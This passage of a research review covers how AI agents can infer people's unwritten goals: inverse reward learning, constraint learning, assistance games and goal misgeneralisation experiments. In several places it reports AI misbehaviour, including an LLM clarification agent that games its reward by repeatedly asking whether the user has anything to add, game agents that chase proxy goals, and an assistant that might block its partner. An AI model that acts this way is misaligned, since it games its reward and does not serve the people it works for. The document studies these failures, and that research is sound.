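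We can separate present from future reward by adding a second environment, in which the same actions lead to different places, or a second person who has the same reward but discounts the future differently. Requiring one reward to fit both cases gives 400 equations for the 200 unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique except for a constant added to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. We cannot identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same result.

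Cao and colleagues stated this condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They arranged the equations in a matrix and computed its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With *n* states, two environments identify the reward if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1. They tested this on a grid of 100 squares, where random steps made up 40 percent of the movement in one environment and 20 percent in the other. The matrix had the required rank, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The reward recovered from two experts with different discount factors in the same grid also matched up to a constant.

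These calculations assume exact knowledge of behaviour and of where each action leads. The rank depends only on where actions lead and on the discount factors, and Rolland and colleagues warn that a tiny error in estimating the former can change it. Cao and colleagues note that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the data become large errors in the inferred reward. Two kitchens that differ by a few centimetres might therefore pass the test with exact data but be too similar to reveal the reward in practice.

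Rolland and colleagues prove that a learner cannot identify the full reward, however many experts it watches, if the situation includes a variable that nobody's actions affect. Suppose the owner likes sunny days. She can't change the weather, so this preference adds the same amount to the reward of every plan, and her choices never reveal it.

Failing to identify the reward often does no harm. The same paper gives a test for whether all the rewards that still fit would recommend the best policy in a particular new environment. They do if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with changing wind, watching four experts who had faced different winds did not identify the reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was still the best one under an unfamiliar wind. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the reward was also unidentified, with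 a rank of 552 when identification required 799. Two settings with productivity shocks of 0.02 and 0.04 were still enough to predict behaviour with shocks of 0.6.

Earlier tasks therefore need to settle only those differences between candidate goals that matter in the next task. The robot doesn't need to know how warm its owner likes the flat until it controls the thermostat. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps too. When Rolland and colleagues told the learner that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two experts were enough to identify the weights exactly.

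### Measuring diversity

If a hundred tasks can teach less than two, a measure of diversity has to do more than count tasks. Amin and colleagues define one for a fixed environment in which the agent can vary only the task reward. They describe each available policy with a list of numbers, which could include how many vases it breaks and how many cupboard doors it leaves open. They subtract the average list from each one and compute the smallest singular value of the result, which is roughly how much the policies vary in the direction where they vary least. If every policy breaks the same number of vases, this score is zero and the value of a vase stays unknown. When the score is above zero, the guaranteed accuracy improves in proportion to it.

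Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give a related measure for models that learn a shared representation, which is a set of features that the model computes once and uses in all its tasks. Each task *j* has its own list of weights α*ⱼ* for combining those features. In the simplest, linear version of the theory, the diversity ν of *t* training tasks is the smallest eigenvalue of

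(α₁α₁ᵀ + α₂α₂ᵀ + … + α*ₜ*α*ₜ*ᵀ)/*t*,

which is the average squared weight that the tasks place on whatever combination of features they use least. The theory compares the representation the model has learned with the correct one. Suppose the learned one adds a certain amount of error to the training tasks on average. The most it can add to a new task that uses the same features is that amount divided by ν.

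Suppose there are two features, one for fragile objects and one for cupboard doors, and each task gives weight 1 to one of them and 0 to the other.

| Training tasks | Diversity ν | Largest extra error on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 about fragile objects | 0 | no guarantee |
| 9,990 about fragile objects, 10 about doors | 0.001 | 1,000 times the training average |
| 5 about fragile objects, 5 about doors | 0.5 | twice the training average |

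Ten balanced tasks give a far better guarantee than ten thousand lopsided ones, provided the model learns the training tasks equally well either way. In practice, more tasks also supply more data, which reduces the training error. We can calculate ν in a model like this one, but we can't read it directly off a real training set because nobody has a list of the features that a large network's tasks require. Calculating ν also means treating the training scores as correct, so a high ν gives no protection against a flaw that all the graders share.

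Differences between training environments can also help a learner discard misleading clues. Invariant prediction methods look for features whose relation to the right answer stays the same in every environment. The best-known is invariant risk minimisation. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes its usual setting, in which stable and misleading features both correlate strongly with the answer in training.

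A robot that learns to recognise clean rooms might find that they also tend to be brighter and quieter. Suppose that in one home, clean rooms score 2 points higher than dirty ones for brightness and 1 point higher for quiet. In a second home, the differences are 1 and 2. Each clue's difference changes between homes, but their sum is 3 points higher in both, so it looks as dependable as the absence of dirt. In a third home, where both differences are 1, the sum is only 2 points higher, and no other weighted combination of the two clues gives the same difference in all three homes. In general, *E* homes impose *E* − 1 conditions on the weights of *k* misleading clues, so some misleading combination still looks dependable unless *E* is larger than *k*.

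*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) proves a result of this form for linear predictors. If there are more environments than misleading features, and the environments vary enough, a predictor that is best in every environment must use only the stable features. With fewer environments, a predictor that relies partly on misleading features can meet the same condition and make fewer errors than the best predictor without them, so training favors it. A camera image or a long conversation contains a great many features that could mislead, so the theorem could require an enormous number of environments.

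### Goals and mistakes

All the results about watching people assume that we know how a person turns goals into actions. We can infer that the vase is worth between 3 and 6 to the owner only if she saw it and compared the routes sensibly. If she refused the longer detour because she was tired and not thinking, the vase may be worth much more to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and oversights. The learner sees only the resulting policy π = *p*(*R*). Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, since a planner may ignore the reward and always output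 π.

Several explanations therefore fully account for the owner's walk round the vase. She may value the vase and plan well. She may want it smashed but always choose the worst way to get what she wants. Or she may want nothing and walk that way out of habit. All three explanations make the same predictions about everything she does.

More tasks don't help, because the theorem assumes the learner knows what the owner would do in every possible situation. Another room with another vase would only show behaviour the learner already knows, and each explanation fits that behaviour too. More tasks helped in the results of Amin and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues because the planner was fixed in advance and only the reward was unknown.

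The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so "values the vase and plans well" is about as simple as its opposite. Explaining the behavior as pure habit is simpler still, because it takes little more than the policy itself. A realistic account would be more complex, because it would have to include human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

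This part of the argument is less secure than the first theorem. It depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and the authors conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, with mostly qualitative support. But the reversed pair alone is a problem, because a robot that chose it would do the opposite of what its owner wants.

Asking people which of their actions were mistakes is of limited help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. A common compromise is to assume that people are rational apart from random mistakes, but this works badly when the mistakes aren't random. If the owner always forgets to close the cupboards, a learner that makes this assumption will conclude that she likes them open, and watching her in more kitchens will make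 the learner more certain.

Yet people constantly infer one another's goals, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. These assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone, but they might come from background knowledge about people, which is part of common sense. It is an open question how few of them would be enough.

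One possible reply is to use several tasks to study the mistakes people make when we know what they want, and then assume that they make similar mistakes in tasks where their goals are unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is part of a continuing effort to drop the assumption of perfect behaviour, and works with a set of feasible rewards.

Another reply is to look inside the person or program that acts. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want to win his money and believe her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his cards are better. Her action is the same, but the steps leading to it would differ, because in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and in the second from Bob's confident manner. Reading those steps requires another assumption,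 about what each internal quantity stands for.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward has also done something that a learner can interpret. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as a complete definition of it. The inference needs an assumption about designers, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states clearly: they tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment where they expect to train the agent. By Bayes' rule,

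P(true | written, training home) ∝ P(written | true, training home) × P(true).

Suppose the owner writes a reward for an empty bin and a small penalty for each step, and tests it in a flat without vases. Taken literally, her reward gives no penalty for breaking a vase. But it would have produced the same good behaviour in that flat whether or not she cared about vases, so the robot can't infer from the omission whether she does. When it meets its first vase, it should be uncertain how bad breaking it would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan to avoid states whose reward is this uncertain. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in their experiments.

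This caution may also make the robot avoid a harmless new rug, and it works only for things that the agent already recognises as possibly valuable. The problem is more serious if the training flat does contain a sofa and the written reward leads the robot to hide rubbish behind it. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in that flat, so the robot treats the hiding as evidence that she doesn't mind.

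The assumption that designers fit a reward to a particular environment may be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy reward as independent of the agent's environment, given the true reward. If people write rewards that way, an agent can't attribute a missing term for vases to the owner's flat having no vases.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner et al., 2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, so no single reward has to work everywhere, and the method combines them as evidence about one true reward. In the room with the 3-step detour, the owner might set the penalty for a broken vase at 10, and the robot would rightly go round. In the room with the 6-step detour, she might set it at 4, and the robot would rightly go straight on. Averaging the penalties gives 7, which would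 send the robot on the long detour that she refuses. Treated as evidence, the first reward shows only that a vase is worth more than 3 steps, and the second only that it is worth fewer than 6. The robot learned the same limits by watching her.

In user studies, Ratner and colleagues found that people produced better rewards, and faster, when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one for all of them. The advantage was greatest when the problem could be split into simpler parts. The method for combining the separate rewards assumes that, given the true reward, what the designer writes for one environment is independent of what she writes for the others. But the same person writes them all. If she forgets the vases in ten homes that contain them, the method treats this as ten independent pieces of evidence that she doesn't care about vases, and assigns that conclusion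 a higher probability with each home.

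## Can methods built to infer goals carry what they learn to new tasks?

The theorems about hidden goals assume ideal data. In practice, a learner has a limited number of demonstrations, and its neural network fits them only approximately, so experiments are needed to find out whether what it learns on some tasks carries over to new ones. Researchers have tested this with agents that learn from expert demonstrations and with agents that practise helping people whose goals they can't see.

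### A reward for good conduct

Glazer and colleagues ran their experiments in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They made up two reward rules that could be shared across tasks, so that they could check what the learner inferred. One rewards the arm for moving its tip at a speed of 0.8, and the other rewards it for keeping the size of its movement commands at 3. They trained expert agents on the task reward plus one of these rules and recorded what the experts did. The learner then had to infer the rule from the recordings and the task rewards.

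The training is adversarial, meaning that two networks compete. A discriminator estimates whether a movement came from an expert or from the learner, and the learner's policy tries to make movements that the discriminator will attribute to an expert. The estimated probability that a movement is an expert's is

D = exp(*f* + *r*(task)) / (exp(*f* + *r*(task)) + π),

where *r*(task) is the known task reward, π is the probability that the learner itself would make the movement, and *f* is a function that the discriminator learns. If experts make a movement more often than the learner does, training raises *f* for that movement. The learner's own reward includes *f*, so it starts to make the movement more often. Each task has its own policy, but all the tasks share one *f*. A movement that is useful only because of where one drawer stands won't distinguish experts from learners on other tasks,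 so *f* should settle on what the experts do everywhere.

Studies of this kind usually check whether the learner imitates the expert. Glazer and colleagues were interested in the reward itself, so they also trained a new agent from scratch on the task reward plus the finished *f*. If *f* expresses the rule, the new agent should learn to follow it.

With recordings from a single task, the new agent did not learn the right speed, even on the same task with the same target. The original learner had learned it from 60,000 recorded attempts. The correlation between *f* and the true rule was only 0.18. A likely explanation is that *f* and the learner change together, so by the end *f* only has to correct the small errors that a nearly perfect learner still makes. Those corrections would be of little use to an agent starting from scratch.

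Glazer and colleagues then recorded experts on five versions of one task, such as closing a drawer in five different places. Finally, they used six tasks with five targets each, and tested the result on a task outside that set. The table shows the new agents' results as a share of the value the rule requires.

| Source of the learned reward | Test | Arm speed | Size of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
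| One task, five targets | New targets, same task | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| One task, five targets | Other tasks | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.63 |
| Six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| None, task reward only | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

On the unseen task, the new agent had a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the true rule and 0.32 for an agent with the task reward alone. Its command size was 2.75, compared with 2.95 for the expert and 1.57 for the agent with the task reward alone. The new agent still completed the task in about 99 percent of attempts. The correlation between *f* and the true rule was now 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size.

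A reward learned on one task seems to have barely helped on the others, since those scores are close to what an agent gets without any learned reward, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. More data can't explain the improvement from one target to five, because the five-target recordings contained 50,000 attempts and the single-target ones 60,000. It may explain part of the improvement with six tasks, since those added six times as many experts as well as more variety.

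The method also depends on having the right task rewards. Glazer and colleagues compared it with a method that had to learn the whole reward for each task, without separating the shared part. Although this second method had expert recordings of the test task, its agents succeeded in only about two thirds of attempts and followed the rules less well than agents with no learned reward.

Both rules are much easier to learn than "break nothing". They apply at every moment of every task, and the rule about command size doesn't depend on where the arm is. The learner never has to recognise a vase, or work out from a few detours that its owner values one. The experts also followed the rules almost perfectly, which people seldom do, and there was only one kind of robot.

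### Prohibitions and penalties

Some roboticists treat the unwritten part of a task as a set of prohibitions. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes an early method of this kind, which searches for routes more efficient than the one the expert took. Because the expert didn't take them, the method treats any such route as breaking some rule.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a repeated game. In each round, one player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current prohibitions allow, and the other then chooses the prohibitions that best separate this behaviour from the expert's. Suppose the household robot's owner detours around both a vase and a rug on her way to the bin. From this chore alone, the robot may conclude that both are forbidden.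 If she crosses the rug to water the plants, the robot can stop treating the rug as forbidden.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. A network trained on one route through the maze learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten routes. Training ten networks separately and combining their answers didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten routes approximately recovered the walls, without any contact with the real maze during training.

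In Kim and colleagues' theory, finding the prohibition exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are pairs of a state and an action, so 400 for a grid with 100 squares and 4 actions. Each expert must also have been able to earn more reward by breaking the rule, because otherwise its obedience gives no information. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough training tasks, the learner will be nearly as safe as the expert on average across new tasks from the same distribution. This guarantee still allows a disaster in one home in a thousand.

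Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, don't assume that anyone has written the task rewards. Their method relies on the fact that if two behaviours each stay within a limit on average, such as a speed limit, alternating between them does too. The learner may use any behaviour whose totals, for features such as speed and distance from other cars, are a weighted average of the demonstrated totals. It treats everything else as unsafe. At a simulated crossroads, it learned from left and right turns and then drove straight on safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to do this well, and when it couldn't find an allowed policy, the car stood still before the junction.

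Kim and colleagues object that this caution could make the learner perform very badly on a new task, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism. Experimenters must also supply the method with the right features and only safe demonstrations. *ILCL* (2025) builds on Kim and colleagues' game to learn rules about the timing of actions. It tests these rules in newly generated environments, but it too supplies the learner with features related to the true rules.

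Lindner and colleagues also prove a limit on the formula used by Glazer and colleagues. Even when the task rewards are known, there may be no shared penalty that explains the experts' behaviour on two tasks. Suppose the owner allows one hour of noisy vacuuming a day. A minute of vacuuming is worth 2 points in one task and 5 in another, and she stops after exactly an hour in both. A penalty of 3 points a minute would prevent any vacuuming in the first task and allow it all day in the second. No other fixed penalty per minute would produce an hour in both, because she stops at the limit however much another minute is worth.

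The experiments showed the same problem. In small grid puzzles, none of the penalty-based methods that Lindner and colleagues tried was safe, not even one that knew the true task rewards. In the driving tests, penalty-based agents usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the reward changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

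However, a strict prohibition can't express every wish either. Glazer and colleagues give the example of electricity, which a robot should use sparingly but may use when necessary. An owner's unwritten wishes probably include both strict limits and preferences that can be outweighed, and a method that assumes only one kind will infer the other incorrectly.

A learned prohibition may also depend on the expert's body or vehicle. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids trees in a forest. A careful driver never hits a tree and never gets so close at high speed that braking would be too late. The demonstrations therefore fit both "do not hit the tree" and "do not enter any state from which hitting the tree is inevitable". Qadri and colleagues prove that learning the constraint from safe demonstrations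 recovers the second, larger set of forbidden states, which depends on how well the expert's car brakes. A car with weaker brakes could obey the learned rule and still crash, while one with better brakes would be more cautious than necessary.

### A head start on a new goal

Shared rules say how to behave during a task, but a robot also has to work out what each new task is for. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to do this from a few demonstrations. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Here the aim is to find starting weights θ from which a small adjustment gives a good reward function for whatever task comes next. In each training task, the method takes some of the demonstrations and computes the adjusted weights

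φ = θ − α∇*L*(θ),

where *L* measures how badly the reward function explains those demonstrations, ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. It then tests φ on other demonstrations of the same task and changes θ so that the adjustment would have worked better.

Xu and colleagues tried this in simulated houses, where the agent had to go to a place or object, or fetch an object and take it somewhere else. They trained on 1,004 tasks and used five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives success rates on the new tasks.

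| Starting point | Fetching, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Going to a place, familiar houses | Going to a place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary training on all earlier tasks | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| Meta-learning | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |

The published totals for familiar houses, 77.3 percent for meta-learning and 65.4 percent for random weights, make the gain look larger than these figures do. If both methods faced the same mix of tasks, meta-learning's total should be about 72 percent.

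Ordinary training on the earlier tasks gave worse results than no earlier training. It fitted one reward function to all the tasks on average, and an average of "fetch the cup" and "go to the bedroom" isn't a useful place to start. Meta-learning did better with the same tasks because it trained the model to infer goals from demonstrations. But it still required demonstrations of the new task. Before the five demonstrations, its success rate was 6 percent for fetching in familiar houses.

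In a simpler two-dimensional world, a network with random starting weights did as well as Xu and colleagues' method once it had 20 or more demonstrations. In both worlds, they assumed that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, though the method also handled houses and objects that did not appear in training.

More recent work tries to use fewer or less complete demonstrations. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses recordings of related tasks to help recognise expert behaviour in a new task with few demonstrations. A second part of its reward measures how far the agent has strayed from that behaviour, which gives the agent some guidance while it explores. This matters, for example, when a robot that has learned to pick up a few mugs encounters one with an unfamiliar shape.

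Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine records of many people who want different things. In their example, a railway line closes and commuters choose new routes according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. Each commuter uses only a few stations, so one person's record isn't enough to predict what they would do elsewhere. Tran and colleagues assume that everyone's choices combine the same few patterns in different proportions. This lets them infer the patterns from many commuters' records and each person's proportions from that person's own record.

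This works only if the people who pass through each station differ enough in what they want. The theory also assumes that people choose nearly optimally and that their choices combine a few patterns. In the experiments, the method recovered preferences for situations that a person's own record didn't cover and predicted behaviour in changed environments better than the methods it was compared with.

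The theorems about two environments assumed exact knowledge of the expert's behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends them to the limited demonstrations available in practice. Researchers can also choose which demonstrations to collect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues first collect some from every available environment, then request more from wherever new demonstrations would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed in their experiments.

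### How an agent learns by helping

An assistant could also learn to infer goals by working alongside people. An assistance game is a task for two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the person can see. Suppose a robot is learning to help lay tables. One round of training goes as follows:

1. A program picks a table layout from a large collection and shows it to the person, but not to the robot.
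2. The person and the robot both move things. The robot sees the table and everything that either of them has done so far.
3. After each move, the program compares the table with the hidden layout and gives both players a point if it has become more like the layout, or takes one away if it has become less like it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to increase its score, and a new round starts with a different layout.

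A robot that always lays the table for four will be wrong in most rounds. To score well across many layouts, it has to infer what the person wants from what she does.

Suppose that 30 percent of the layouts are for six people and the rest are for two. If the robot puts out a third plate straight away, it gains a point with probability 0.3 and loses one with probability 0.7, for an average of −0.4. It does better to wait. Now the person extends the table, which people do in 80 percent of rounds with six places and 10 percent of rounds with two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of six places rises to

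(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77,

and a third plate is now worth about 0.55 points on average. Nobody has to program this calculation into the robot. A policy that behaves as if it had made the calculation earns more reward, so training favours it.

The person's approval doesn't affect the score, so the robot gains nothing by fooling her. This is true only because the training program has the correct goal for each round and scores the robot against it. If none of the layouts required the glasses to be intact, the robot would learn nothing about breakages, no matter how many tables it laid. Assistance games train an agent to infer which goal a person has, but the designer still has to make sure that the training goals include everything that matters.

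### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Placing or removing a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point if it moves it further away. The test houses were not in the training set, but they came from the same collection as the training houses.

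A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this, although it could easily build a house when it knew the plan. Early in training, the assistant put most of its blocks in the wrong place and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but even the best version built only 7 percent of the house. They also warn that an assistant rewarded this way might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

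AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its network predicts which type of block the plan has at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and pick the most promising one. The assistant never sees the real plan while it is acting, but during training the algorithm compares its predicted plan with the real one. Unlike PPO, it therefore learns to predict the goal using the real plan as well as the score.

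The assistant built 27 percent of the house, and its simulated partner needed 158 building actions instead of 200. The assistant did equally well without the search at test time, so the search was mainly useful during training. The comparison with PPO suggests that training on many hidden goals is not enough to make an agent infer them, since both algorithms had the same goals and rewards but only one learned to infer the goals well.

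Training takes far more rounds than real people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a realistic simulated person. Agents trained to build as well as possible were much too fast, finishing about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. Networks trained to copy people were too slow, at about 17 percent. Combining copying with planning produced a simulated person that finished 44 percent, and the final assistant trained with it. The copying part used only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

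AssistanceZero then helped real people, who each built the same house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the human expert. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the rest of the extra blocks.

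The imitation-trained assistant was a weak comparison because it learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, plus simulated recordings of people building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, because raters would struggle to judge a single action, such as a step to the left. There is also no proof that AssistanceZero finds the best way to help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents learning methods with such proofs, but notes that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

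### Assistants for people who don't say everything

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task instead of a house plan. One model would play a person who wants the task done, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had done it. The judge would know the hidden goal, so an assistant that misled the simulated person would still lose points. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, which training on ratings of single answers discourages.

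Several groups now train assistants with simulated users in roughly this way. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), judges see what the user intends and score the whole conversation, while the assistant sees only the messages. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the UserRL training framework, whose simulated users need help with travel plans or have intentions that the assistant must clarify. The survey also describes a 2025 method that rewrites precise requests as vague ones and produces an agent that asks questions only when it needs to.

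Some evidence suggests that such training helps. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a small assistant, with 1.5 billion weights, against three simulated users. All three versions scored higher for user satisfaction than the original model. But the higher scores may come from better answers to requests that were already clear, so they don't show how well the assistant infers what people leave out.

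One experiment shows how this training can go wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewarded an agent for drawing out information about a user's hidden instructions. The simulated user was cooperative and tended to answer even vague questions with the next part of the instructions, so the agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything else to add. This earned high rewards in training but failed in harder cases, where the agent needed to ask about a particular detail. The researchers replaced the simulated user with a stricter one during training.

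This is reward hacking by an agent built to find out what people want. Varying the hidden instructions couldn't prevent it, because the simulated user had the same flaw whatever the instructions were.

Less cooperative users aren't always better training partners, though. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) has simulated users leave out information that the reward depends on. It reports that none of the training schedules it discusses serves these "weak" users better than training with strong users does. This may be because, when a user never reveals an important detail, the assistant's score depends partly on a lucky guess, which teaches it little.

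Researchers can also test the ability to infer goals on its own. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives a language model a person's plan and the goals a robot knows about, and asks what else the person wants. In a second experiment, the model can first ask questions, which another language model answers as the person because using real people would have been too expensive. Such tests show whether a model can draw the right conclusion from the evidence it has, but a simulated person may explain their goals more clearly than a real one would.

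### Goals outside the training range

A new goal may combine familiar parts in a new way, or it may contain something that no training goal contained. The Minecraft assistant handled the first kind well. It had never seen the test houses, but they had walls and roofs like those in training. We can't infer from this what it would do for someone who wants to build a bridge, or to knock down half a house and leave a ruin, because every goal in its training was a house.

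Under Bayes' rule, an agent that gives a goal zero probability at the start will never come to believe in it, whatever the person does. Suppose the robot has learned to help with tables by training only on layouts for meals, and its owner wants to clear hers for a jigsaw puzzle. Each time she takes away a plate, the robot concludes that one fewer guest is coming. It interprets every correction as a slightly different meal, so when the table is bare, it may well start laying it again.

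A neural network doesn't assign exact zeros, so it might do better than this. But no round of its training could have taught it to recognise a jigsaw as the goal, or to detect that its owner's actions fitted none of the meals it was trained on. Designers could add rounds in which the right response is to stop and ask, but those rounds would also be based on goals the designers had thought of.

People can also fall outside the training range. An assistant learns what an action means from the partners it trains with, so it may misread someone who behaves differently. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may adapt to a narrow range of conversations and then fail with real people. In the Minecraft study, what the assistant learned with simulated builders did carry over to real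 ones, but the simulation was based on recordings of people doing the same job.

Unusually, Lindner and colleagues' method has a built-in response to the unfamiliar. It assumes that any behaviour outside the range of its demonstrations is unsafe. In simulated driving tests, this kept the car within the rules even among drivers more aggressive than those it had learned from. It also sometimes made the car stay where it was, which on a real road could hold up the drivers behind it.

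## Do game-playing agents learn the intended goal when their training is more varied?

Most agents train on a score alone, without any method designed to infer goals. Video games are convenient for testing what such agents learn because experimenters can generate thousands of levels, keep the reward correct in all of them, and then move a single object. Since the rewards are correct, these experiments are about goal misgeneralisation and provide little evidence about reward hacking.

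### A hundred million levels, one coin position

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then ran past a moved coin to the end. The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When they did this in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further.

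Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as before. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ran to the end. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it was collecting only the coins that happened to be in its way. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in a level.

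Giving every level a different layout did have an effect. The agent couldn't memorise a series of moves, so it had to learn to navigate unfamiliar levels, and it used this skill to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider such skill a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that has only memorised its moves gets stuck in a new level.

It is hard to predict how much the relevant feature has to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent improved as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised them somewhat, because going to the corner no longer earned full reward.

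An agent can also learn a proxy goal that doesn't perfectly match the intended goal even during training. In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn reward. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it received rewards.

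### Two proxies in one agent

These agents have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices, so we might expect both parts to learn the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been in training, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

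The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Anyone who had examined the critic to infer the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Correcting the critic also might not be enough, because the actor can learn a proxy for whatever the critic values.

### Cases that training left out

Longer games can expose agents to situations missing from shorter ones, even if the rules and starting positions stay the same. Shah and colleagues built a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains one point for collecting an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent does best by collecting shields while monsters remain, and apples once the monsters are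 gone.

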